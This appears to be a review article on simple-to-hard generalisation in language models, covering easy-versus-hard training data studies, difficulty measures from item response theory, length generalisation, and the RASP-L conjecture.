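# Simple-to-Hard Generalisation in Autoregressive Models

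## What it means to train on simple instances and test on hard ones

A model shows simple-to-hard generalisation when it gets better at the hard instances of a task after training only on simple ones. For example, a model might train on sums of two-digit numbers and then add ten-digit numbers more accurately than before. The literature also uses "easy-to-hard generalisation" and "logical extrapolation" for much the same thing. Much of the recent work is on autoregressive models, which include most large language models. These models produce output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the earlier ones.

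Simple-to-hard generalisation matters in practice because correct answers to hard problems are expensive, and sometimes nobody has them. People who hold or are working towards a physics doctorate can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong, according to a figure cited in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, has no training set. If easy data is enough, a developer can pay only for labels that people get right. Such generalisation matters more for problems whose solutions people cannot readily judge. AI safety researchers call the difficulty of giving a model a good training signal on these problems the scalable oversight problem.

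### From mazes to language models

Work on the question began with recurrent networks, which apply the same block of computation again and again. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, trace it back to the Neural Turing Machine, which learned to copy and sort sequences and then handled much longer ones, and to the Neural GPU, which did the same for addition and multiplication. The question took its present form in 2021, when Schwarzschild and colleagues published *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*. They trained recurrent networks on mazes of 9×9 squares, and the networks could then solve mazes of 13×13. In symbols, such a network computes

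$$f(x;m) = h(r^m(p(x)))$$

where p encodes the maze x, the block r runs m times, and h reads off the path. Whoever runs the network can raise m at test time, so a harder maze gets more computation.

Raising m too far degraded the outputs. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking". To address this, they fed the original maze back in at every iteration and trained the network to continue from partial solutions produced after a random number of iterations, so that it could not learn to depend on the iteration count. The new networks, still trained only on 9×9 mazes, solved mazes as large as 201×201.

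*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) showed that the network from Bansal's group had learned something narrower than how to solve mazes in general. Given 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze at sizes up to 99×99. Earlier tests had made the mazes harder only by making them larger. But all of the training mazes had started in a dead end and contained no loops. When the start square had more than one open neighbour, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% on 9×9 mazes, the size used in training. Loops also lowered accuracy sharply, and extra iterations did not help.

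Recurrent networks remain an active line of research, but an ordinary language model has no adjustable setting like m. It does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it can do more only by writing more tokens.

### How the models produce and learn text

At each position an autoregressive model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook, writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product:

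$$P(w_{1:N})=\prod_{k=1}^{N}P(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

The factor for the k-th token is its probability given all the tokens before it, which the symbol after the bar stands for.

To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct next token a small probability. The trainer also chooses which tokens count. With S as the set of chosen positions, the loss is

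$$L=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\log P(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

A correct token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.99 adds 0.01. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (Park, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) is the main controlled study of the subject in models that accept images. In its training on image questions, S contains only the solution, so the model conditions on the question but isn't trained to reproduce it.

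This procedure, applied to a pretrained model with example inputs and the outputs it should give, is supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning uses a different signal. The model writes its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward outputs more probable. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the usual objective as

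$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here R is the reward for output y on input x, p₀ is the model before training and q the model after it. The KL term measures how far q has drifted from p₀, and β sets the price of drifting. Supervised fine-tuning therefore needs somebody, or some program, to supply the outputs. Reinforcement learning can make do with a way of checking them. (Hase and colleagues use "finetuning" more loosely: for them it includes placing solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.)

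Chain of thought means solution steps written out as text before the final answer. In one school problem that Hase and colleagues reprint, a man hires a driver to take him 30 miles to work and 30 miles back, 250 days a year. He pays 2 dollars a mile plus a bonus of 150 dollars a month, and the task is to find the yearly cost. A model can output 31,800 immediately, or it can first write that a day costs 120 dollars, that 250 days cost 30,000, and that the bonuses come to 1,800. If it writes the steps, the intermediate numbers become part of the sequence, and later predictions can use them. If the training examples contain such steps, the loss can include them as well as the answer.

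A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small trainable component, called the projector or adapter, converts these lists into the format the language model uses for its tokens. The converted patches go before the text tokens, and the model then predicts the next token as it would for text alone. In the model Naghashyar and colleagues examined, an image takes up 575 positions. Park and colleagues built theirs from the language model Llama3-8B and two image encoders, training first the adapter alone and then all the weights together. The same language model can therefore receive a table as typed text or as a few hundred converted patches, and nothing in the design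 guarantees that it will handle both equally well.

### Three ways to be harder

"Hard" covers at least three different things, and a model may cope with one and fail at another.

An instance can be harder because it needs more steps of a kind the model already knows, and generalising to such instances is called length generalisation. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives the example of training on three-step plans and testing on five-step plans. Scores tend to fall with length even when the skill transfers fully. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 10 steps without error in 90% of cases and 30 steps in 74%. A lower score on long instances is therefore weak evidence that nothing transferred.

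An instance can also combine known steps in a new way. In *OMEGA*, a benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), the training problems are to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factors into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and the second into (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. The solution is short, but it combines the idea of a common divisor with the handling of polynomials. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models, they saw notable gains on more complex instances of a familiar problem, limited gains on new combinations, and little or no improvement on problems that call for a different approach altogether.

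A question can also be hard because it requires rarer knowledge. "Which gas do plants take in from the air?" is a primary-school question, while "Which enzyme fixes that gas?" is a university one, though answering either takes no more than one step. The easy fact doesn't imply the hard one, so no number of easy questions like this can teach a model that the enzyme is rubisco. If a model does better on the hard questions after training on the easy ones, the knowledge must have come from its pretraining.

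Real test sets mix these kinds of difficulty. Hase and colleagues sorted questions by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and several other measures, and found that the measures differ a good deal in practice. Park and colleagues built table, grid and analogy puzzles whose hard versions lengthen the solution or recombine its parts. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) argues that much of the dispute over easy and hard training data rests on coarse two-way splits. Other work replaces these splits with difficulty scores estimated from models' answers.

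Changing the representation is a separate problem from increasing the difficulty, although studies often test both. In the planning study, most methods of training on easy instances raised scores on harder ones in the same representation, but plain supervised fine-tuning was the exception. When the representation changed, the gains were close to zero or negative.

### The comparisons a claim of transfer needs

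A score on hard problems after easy training means little alone. Hase and colleagues set it between two others: the score of the same model before any training, and its score after training on hard data. From these they compute the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Untrained}}$$

The untrained, easy-trained and hard-trained models are all scored on hard test problems. Suppose the easy-trained model scores 54% and the hard-trained model 60%. If the untrained model scored 40%, training on easy data recovered 70% of the gain from training on hard data. If it scored 50%, easy data recovered only 40% of that gain, even though the two trained models are still 6 points apart.

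The hard-trained model matters because some tasks are beyond a given model whatever data it is trained on. Park and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on a task of reading out consecutive table cells. The model failed on runs of 15 to 20 cells even after training on text examples of that length. Its failure on those runs after training on runs of 5 to 10 cells therefore does not show whether simple training transfers.

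The ratio is unreliable when hard training barely helps, because the denominator is then close to zero and small fluctuations can change the result greatly. Errors in the hard labels can also lower the hard-trained score and make easy data look better than it is. That may still be the right comparison for a developer with a fixed budget, since the hard data they could get would contain such errors, but it is a confound for a scientist who wants to know what a model carries over from simple problems. The untrained score can mislead too. If a model can solve the problems but writes its answers in a form the marking script rejects, it will score near zero, and almost any training will then appear to help a great deal.

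### Drawing out a skill or teaching one

That last case is part of a larger distinction between elicitation, where training draws out a skill the model already has from pretraining, and teaching, where training adds a skill the model lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model can score the same before training in both cases. The two should differ in how much the training data has to contribute, which they propose to measure in bits. For each training example, they take the model's loss on the answer when it first saw the example, subtract the trained model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences. The total should be small for a latent skill, because the skill should surface after few examples. They also separate out the early drop in loss that comes from learning the answer format,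 which is not a gain in capability.

Li and Liu distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching one by whether the original model could produce the behaviour within a realistic number of attempts, not by whether the training is supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, the model already has the skill and training only has to make it frequent. The increase can be large, because the solution to the objective above multiplies each output's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 22,000. An answer that appeared once in a thousand attempts now appears about 96% of the time, but one that would have appeared once in ten billion attempts still appears only about twice in a million. Supervised fine-tuning can teach something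 new if the demonstrations come from a stronger model or from a search that the original model could not have carried out.

Repeated sampling of the untrained model is thus a useful test, but only where guessing is very unlikely to succeed. On a four-option question, a model with no knowledge will soon pick the right letter by chance.

Much of the disagreement about simple-to-hard generalisation is about whether training draws out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy questions draw out knowledge from pretraining, including the knowledge needed for hard questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) takes a similar view of pretrained models in general, and holds that later training adds little to what they can already do. If so, good results on school and university questions don't show how well a model would generalise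 a skill it had to learn from the simple examples themselves. Park and colleagues tried to study that case by designing puzzles that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models of 2024, found difficult even in their simple versions, and using supervised training to teach the skill. Even there the distinction is unclear, because a model that cannot follow a path through 35 table cells may already have been able to read any one of them.

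## How far fine-tuning on easy questions carries over to hard ones

Two studies of ordinary question answering came to opposite conclusions. In 2024 Hase and colleagues reported that training a language model on easy questions improves its answers to hard ones almost as much as training on hard questions does. A year later *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, by Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues, found that training at one level of difficulty mostly helps at or near that level, and can leave a model worse than before at levels further away. The studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other, but experiments from 2026 rule out some possible reasons for the disagreement.

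### The case for easy data

Hase and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model that is now far behind the leading ones. They used the base version, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Their questions came from four datasets. ARC contains US school science questions from third to eighth grade. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, from which they took 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions in science, maths and computing. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K contains school maths word problems.

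Six of the seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade, approximate how hard a question is for people. The seventh is based on the probability that a few models with about 7 billion parameters assign to the right answer. In ARC, easy questions were at third to fifth grade level and hard ones at eighth. In GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps to solve and hard ones took six to eleven.

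The training was very light. Most results used eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Others used 160 training examples, either to fit a simple classifier to the model's internal activations or to fine-tune the model with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each QLoRA run made about 12 updates. Training was limited to 160 examples because the 603 college questions had to supply both a hard training set and a hard test set.

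With examples in the prompt, easy data recovered between 70% and 100% of the supervision gap, the gain that hard training data gives over no training. Easy and hard examples worked equally well on ARC and MMLU, and on MMLU this held for the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2. With QLoRA, recovery stayed in the same range on three of the datasets but not on GSM8K, where fine-tuning on easy problems carried over less well to hard ones.

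The range of 70% to 100% is uncertain because a small gap between the untrained and hard-trained models' scores magnifies chance errors. Suppose the untrained model scores 50%, the hard-trained model 60% and the easy-trained model 58%, so easy data recovers 80% of the gap. A chance error of two points in the easy-trained score changes the recovery by 20 percentage points. If hard training had raised the score only to 52%, the same error would change it by 100. The real gaps were small on three of the four datasets, roughly 6 to 10 points over all questions. For hard questions sorted by grade or number of steps, the estimated fractions of the gap recovered, with 95% intervals, were 0.96 ± 0.10 on ARC, 0.97 ± 0.59 on MMLU, 0.79 ± 0.60 on GSM8K and 0.72 ± 0.93 on StrategyQA. The StrategyQA interval is wide enough to include both easy data lowering the score and easy data beating hard data by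 a wide margin. ARC is the only dataset where the interval rules out a recovery of less than half.

Recovery also fell as the training questions got easier. On college science questions, a prompt of eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap. A prompt of ten third-grade questions recovered 57%, which is still striking given how much easier those questions are than the test questions.

The likely reason is that the examples teach very little. On GSM8K the untrained model solved about 5% of all problems, and eight worked examples raised that to 56%. Eight examples can't have taught it arithmetic, so they must have prompted it to use an ability it already had. Part of the gain may come only from setting out answers in the expected form, which raises the recovery. Suppose the untrained model scores 5%, one trained on easy questions scores 25%, and one trained on hard questions scores 30%.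 Easy data has then recovered 20 of the 25 points, or 80%. If examples that showed only the form would have raised the score to 20%, easy data has recovered 5 of the remaining 10 points, or 50%.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the model was only learning the format by giving it trivially simple examples in the right format on MMLU and StrategyQA. Scores on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples in the prompt, so they concluded that the model was learning more than the format. They did not run this test on GSM8K, where the jump in scores was largest.

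Easy data can be the better choice for a developer even if each example helps less than a hard one, provided easy labels cost less. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one and compared training sets of equal cost. More often than not, the easy set gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy data also did better on MMLU when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

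### Difficulty measured from models' answers

Kordi and colleagues suspected that the literature was contradictory partly because it relied on human ideas of difficulty. (One earlier study, by Zhiqing Sun and colleagues in 2024, had found that models which grade answers can generalise from easy problems even where models which write answers do not.) They turned to item response theory, the statistics that testing organisations use to estimate how hard an exam question is and how able each student is. Here the students are language models. In the simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty β:

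$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on a question of difficulty 3. The fitting procedure estimates abilities and difficulties together from a large table of right and wrong answers.

Kordi and colleagues took that table from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with results for thousands of models. Each of their six datasets had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. More elaborate versions of the theory add further numbers for each question, such as the chance of guessing it, but these gave odd results. One placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale. The simple version was very stable, giving almost exactly the same order of questions with a random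 quarter of the models as with the full set. If every model has answered every question, sorting questions by Rasch difficulty gives the same order as sorting them by the share of models that got them wrong.

This order agrees poorly with human measures of difficulty. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH (a set of competition problems), and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. But the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. One third-grade question, about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, ranked in the hardest tenth of ARC, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. A college question about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen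 group from one molecule to another ranked in the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro.

Wrong answer keys don't seem to explain the mismatch. When Kordi and colleagues checked the hardest tenth of GSM8K by hand, they found five mislabelled questions, under 4% of the group. Selection may explain some of it, because their version of MATH contained only problems from the top difficulty level, so human difficulty could not vary much. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short written answers, similarly found that models did not reliably do worse on items that human graders disagreed about. This is only loose support, though, because disagreement between graders is not the same as the difficulty of an exam question.

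*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) investigates why some questions are harder for models than others. It starts with the same Rasch estimates, then has a language model compare groups of hard and easy questions and generate hypotheses about what separates them. The researchers keep the hypotheses that best explain the difficulty of held-out questions.

For the training experiments, Kordi and colleagues split each dataset into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Each run updated all the weights and lasted five epochs.

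Gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank with distance. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, the 14B Qwen model improved on nearby easy groups, but the benefit faded quickly from the sixth group up. In several cases, accuracy on distant groups fell below its level before fine-tuning. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on hard questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. Accuracy on ARC showed almost no change whichever group was used for training, while GSM8K showed moderate transfer in Qwen models and hardly any in Llama models.

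### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Hase and colleagues ask how much of the gain from hard data easy data can match, while Kordi and colleagues ask whether training on easy data beats no training. If the untrained model scores 70%, the hard-trained one 71% and the easy-trained one 70.8%, easy data has recovered 80% of the gap but raised the score by only 0.8 points. ARC may be such a case. Kordi and colleagues could not have calculated the recovery because they trained on every question in a difficulty group, leaving none to test a model trained at the same level. The nearest substitute would be to compare models trained on the easiest and the second-hardest groups, both tested on the hardest. But the difference in comparisons cannot explain why some of Kordi's scores fell below the untrained model's, when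 easy examples raised scores on hard questions in Hase's datasets.

Kordi and colleagues emphasise how difficulty is defined. If the questions humans label "easy" and "hard" overlap heavily in how difficult models find them, then training on one group and testing on the other barely tests transfer. That is a fair criticism of the results by school grade, but it does not apply to Hase's seventh measure, which came from models. That measure compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, equivalent to training on the bottom three of ten groups and testing on the top three. Recovery remained high. The measure was cruder than Kordi's, since it came from only four small models, and a noisy measure would blur the two groups together. Still, the switch from human to model-based judgements of difficulty does not by itself explain why the two studies' results differ.

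Both studies find that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grows, and Kordi and colleagues note that this fits the earlier result. How fast it weakens depends on the task. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) measured transfer in the opposite direction, from the hardest level of a task to the easier ones. Training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles kept lowering the loss at every easier level, but the effect was much weaker on programming problems and synthetic maths problems. A single figure for how far training carries over is therefore unlikely to hold across datasets.

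#### The number of training examples

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that many of the conflicting findings come from ignoring the size of the training set. They fine-tuned two maths models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 128,000 problems, with each set drawn from one of seven difficulty levels. An intermediate level worked best for a given number of examples, and the best level became harder as that number grew. Removing the hardest tenth of a training set helped when the set was small and hurt when it was large. The pattern held whether they measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution, by the untrained model's loss or by another model's failure rate. This is further evidence that the choice of measure is not decisive.

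To find out why, they generated maths problems with a set number of arithmetic operations. The starting model had already been trained on problems with two to eight operations. Further training on relatively easy problems raised its accuracy on easy test problems and lowered it on harder ones, much as in Kordi's results. Training on a small number of very hard problems lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty. The model had fitted those problems but did not generalise even to new ones of the same difficulty.

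Liu and colleagues explain the trade-off with a standard bound from learning theory. Leaving out small logarithmic terms, it is

$$\text{test loss}\;\lesssim\;\text{training loss}+C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pre}})}{2n}}+C\cdot\mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{test}},D_{\text{train}})$$

Here C is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. The KL term measures how far training moves the model from its starting point. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harder training data may need a bigger change to the model, which raises the square-root term, but it also resembles a hard test more closely, which lowers the TV term. More examples shrink only the square-root term, so with plenty of data the main thing left to reduce is the TV term, which harder training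 data lowers when the test is hard.

The bound suits their experiments, whose tests mix difficulty levels, but it is uninformative about pure simple-to-hard generalisation. If every training problem is easy and every test problem is hard, the two sets don't overlap, so TV equals 1. The last term is then C, and the bound guarantees only that the loss will not exceed its maximum.

The number of training examples does not explain the disagreement between Hase and Kordi either. Hase's training sets had at most 160 examples in the main comparisons, and Kordi's had between about 75 and 1,200, so they were similar in size on several datasets.

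#### What the models could already do

The two studies also started from different kinds of model. A base model often has to learn from the examples that it should answer the question, whereas an instruction-tuned model has already learned this. Easy examples therefore have less ability left to bring out in an instruction-tuned model, and fine-tuning can do more damage. This would explain why ARC scores barely changed in Kordi's experiments. It also fits the result on generated problems, where the starting model had already been trained on the task. But the explanation is untested, because Kordi and colleagues trained no base models. Hase and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned version of Llama-2, but not with five rounds of full fine-tuning.

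Neither study can show how well a model generalises a skill that is new to it, because correct answers to hard knowledge questions depend on pretraining. Both groups acknowledge that the model may have seen the test questions in pretraining. Hase's group suspected that one of their comparison models, Qwen-72B, had been trained on StrategyQA. Easy and hard prompts could draw out a memorised answer equally well, which would make easy data look more effective than it is.

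#### The way of training

Later work provides fairly direct evidence about only one of these differences, the training method. A prompt cannot erase anything from the weights, and Hase's QLoRA runs made about a dozen small updates. Kordi updated all the weights, using a batch size of eight and five passes over a group, which works out to about 50 updates on the smallest dataset and 750 on the largest.

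Results on MATH suggest that fine-tuning can lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the answers or solutions supplied with the dataset, every model fell well below its score before fine-tuning. They then switched to correct solutions written by a Qwen or Llama model, so that the training text resembled what the models would produce themselves. They describe this replacement only for MATH, so some of the losses at distant difficulty levels on the other datasets may come from the form of the training answers.

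Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, come closer to isolating the effect of the training method. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of premises and steps, as well as "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out which. For example, models trained on puzzles with three to six characters were tested on puzzles with seven to ten. On these puzzles and on one of the two kinds of word problem, supervised fine-tuning on written solutions sometimes lowered accuracy on the harder instances below its level before training. Reinforcement learning on the same easy range generally raised that accuracy, provided the model had some ability to begin with. Both methods were compared using the same starting models, difficulty scale and gap between training and test difficulty,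 so the difference must lie in how the models were trained. Because the problems were synthetic, memorised test questions are also an unlikely explanation.

In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and a stronger model supplies the training signal on them, which places the method between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tried this with either grade-school problems or some of the hardest problems in a large maths collection. Both worked, though a mixture of difficulties generally worked better than either. This agrees with Kordi's advice to include a range of difficulties, although how much it hurts to leave some out seems to depend on the method.

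Supervised fine-tuning on easy problems can also improve performance on harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler planning problems. Fine-tuning on only the questions and final answers brought no improvement on harder plans. Two other supervised methods added written reasoning, one from a stronger model and the other from the model's own successful attempts. Both raised accuracy on plans more complex than any in the training set.

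## How written steps help with longer and recombined problems

Written reasoning helped with harder plans partly because of the design of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, whether the problem has three steps or three hundred. In each layer, an attention step gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately.

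### Why models trained on short problems fail on long ones

Attention alone captures little about token order, so most transformers add a positional encoding, which marks each token's position. In the simplest scheme, the model learns a separate vector for every position. If no training sequence has more than 50 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 51, and the model's behaviour there is arbitrary. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, avoided this problem by packing several unrelated examples into each training sequence and shifting them by random amounts, so that every position received training. Their models still scored about 0% on longer additions and on longer instances of parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Untrained positions therefore explain only part of the failure on longer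 problems.

A model can also fit its training problems with a shortcut that works only at their length. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to count from one number to another, using sequences of a single length, it did not generalise to other lengths at all. Mixing lengths helped there, but it does not guarantee that a model learns one rule for all of them. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by some fixed number. They compared the data needed to learn each length separately with the data needed to learn all lengths together:

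$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L}N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

Here Nₙ is the smallest number of examples from which a model learns sums of exactly n numbers, and N_joint is the smallest number from which a single model learns every length up to L. If learning one length helps with another, κ is above 1. For a six-layer transformer adding modulo 5 and writing out the partial sums, κ was 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed more than three times as much data as separate models for each length combined. About 30 examples were enough to learn sums of exactly ten numbers, while learning sums of two to ten numbers took roughly 1,100.

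Even a model with the right rule will make occasional mistakes, and these compound. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n steps are correct is

$$P(\text{all correct})=p^n$$

This formula gave the earlier figure of 74% for 30 steps at 99% accuracy per step. To complete 300 steps without error 90% of the time, a model must average no more than about one mistake in 2,850 steps.

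Real errors need not be independent or equally likely at each step. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, give a version that drops both assumptions. Let hₖ be the chance that step k is wrong, given that every earlier step was right. Then

$$P(\text{all correct})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-h_k)$$

Suppose a model trained on problems of up to ten steps has a 1% chance of error on each of the first ten steps and a 5% chance on each of the next twenty. It then completes all 30 steps in 32% of cases, compared with 74% if the error rate had stayed at 1%. If p is the accuracy per step within the training length and n is the number of steps, a score that drops much faster than pⁿ on longer problems suggests that individual steps have become less reliable, not just more numerous.

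### One long computation or many short ones

To find the parity of 1 0 1 1, a transformer that must answer immediately has to process all the digits in parallel. It could count the 1s and check whether the total is odd, but a longer string may have a total larger than any in the training data. If the model instead writes the running parity after each digit, it produces "odd, odd, even, odd". Each word depends only on the previous word and one digit, so the same small operation works for every digit, however long the string is. The model can repeat this operation because autoregressive generation runs the whole network again for every token.

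Written steps also let a transformer solve more problems in principle. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier proofs. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a highly parallel circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages however long the input is. Tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements probably lies outside TC⁰, but a transformer can represent a solution if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

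But parity is in TC⁰, and Zhou's models still failed to learn it without written steps. A theory of length generalisation therefore has to explain which representable solutions a transformer will learn from short examples.

### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues based their answer on RASP, a small programming language that other researchers designed in 2021 to mirror the transformer. Each line of a RASP program corresponds roughly to one layer. A program can apply a function to each element of a sequence separately, or use a simulated attention step to fetch or combine values from other positions. It cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L, the "learnable" version, adds further limits. Variables are small whole numbers, and a program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic with positions,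 such as calculating where the middle of the input is.

The conjecture concerns transformers trained until they have mastered problems of the training lengths. Such a model is likely to succeed at longer ones if three conditions hold:

- a single transformer could perform the task at every length;
- its solution can be written as a short RASP-L program;
- the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails elsewhere.

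A short program can count from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, for example, the model should write 2 3 4 5. The program looks up the two given numbers, starts with the first, adds one to the last number it wrote, and stops at the second. None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100.

Whether copying has a short RASP-L program depends on whether tokens repeat in the string. If every token is different, the program can find the token it has just written in the original and output the one that follows. Transformers learn this lookup readily. Models trained on strings of up to 40 distinct tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string contains only two different tokens, such as a a b a, the lookup fails because the last token written occurs in many places. The program would have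 to work out its position in the copy and go to the matching position in the original, which RASP-L does not allow. Models trained on these strings failed completely at greater lengths.

#### Changing the format

If the conjecture is right, rewriting a task so that it has a shorter program should improve generalisation. Addition was the main test. To work out 54 + 37 = 91, a model has to match each digit of the answer to the right pair of digits in the question, which requires arithmetic on positions. It also writes the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. Zhou and colleagues put a letter in front of each digit, making the question a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7, and reversed the answer to b 1 a 9. The letters let the model find matching digits by lookup, and the reversal means each carry depends on a digit the model has just written.

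Zhou and colleagues tested these models on sums with the longest possible carries, such as 381 + 619, where a carry passes through every column. Most models that used letters and reversed answers, and were trained on numbers of more than 40 digits, added 50-digit numbers perfectly. No model that used letters but wrote its answers in the ordinary order generalised to these sums, though such models did manage longer sums of random numbers. Random sums rarely contain long carries, so a model can get them right by checking only a few neighbouring columns. When the training data was changed to include carries of every length, models that wrote their answers in the ordinary order also learned to handle long carries.

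A similar method worked for parity. The model received a letter before each digit and wrote down the letter of every 1, followed by a plus or minus sign for the parity so far. Some models trained on strings of up to 30 digits then solved 50-digit strings perfectly, as did all models trained on strings of up to 45 digits.

Written steps can also make a task harder. Finding the most frequent token in a string takes a short program, because attention is well suited to comparing counts. Without written steps, models trained on strings of at most 10 tokens were still right about half the time at length 60. Zhou and colleagues then had models write out how often each token occurred, in ascending order, before answering. Accuracy on longer strings fell, even though a person might well work this way. The model now had to turn its internal counts into numerals and sort them, which takes a longer program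 than answering directly.

These experiments are good evidence for the conjecture because changing the format had the predicted effect in both directions. But the conjecture doesn't specify how short a "short" program must be, so one can explain away a failure afterwards by calling the program too long. Addition with ordinary answers also has a RASP-L program, though a longer one, and models learned it only from better data. Failing to find a short program for a task also doesn't prove that none exists.

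### What later theory established

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with a precisely defined language called C-RASP. Its main operation counts the earlier positions that meet some condition, and programs can add, subtract and compare these counts. They proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner will eventually generalise to longer inputs. This learner picks very nearly the simplest transformer, by a specific measure, that fits every input up to length n/2 perfectly. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. The theorem does not give a value for "large enough", and real training does not include every short input or search for the simplest model.

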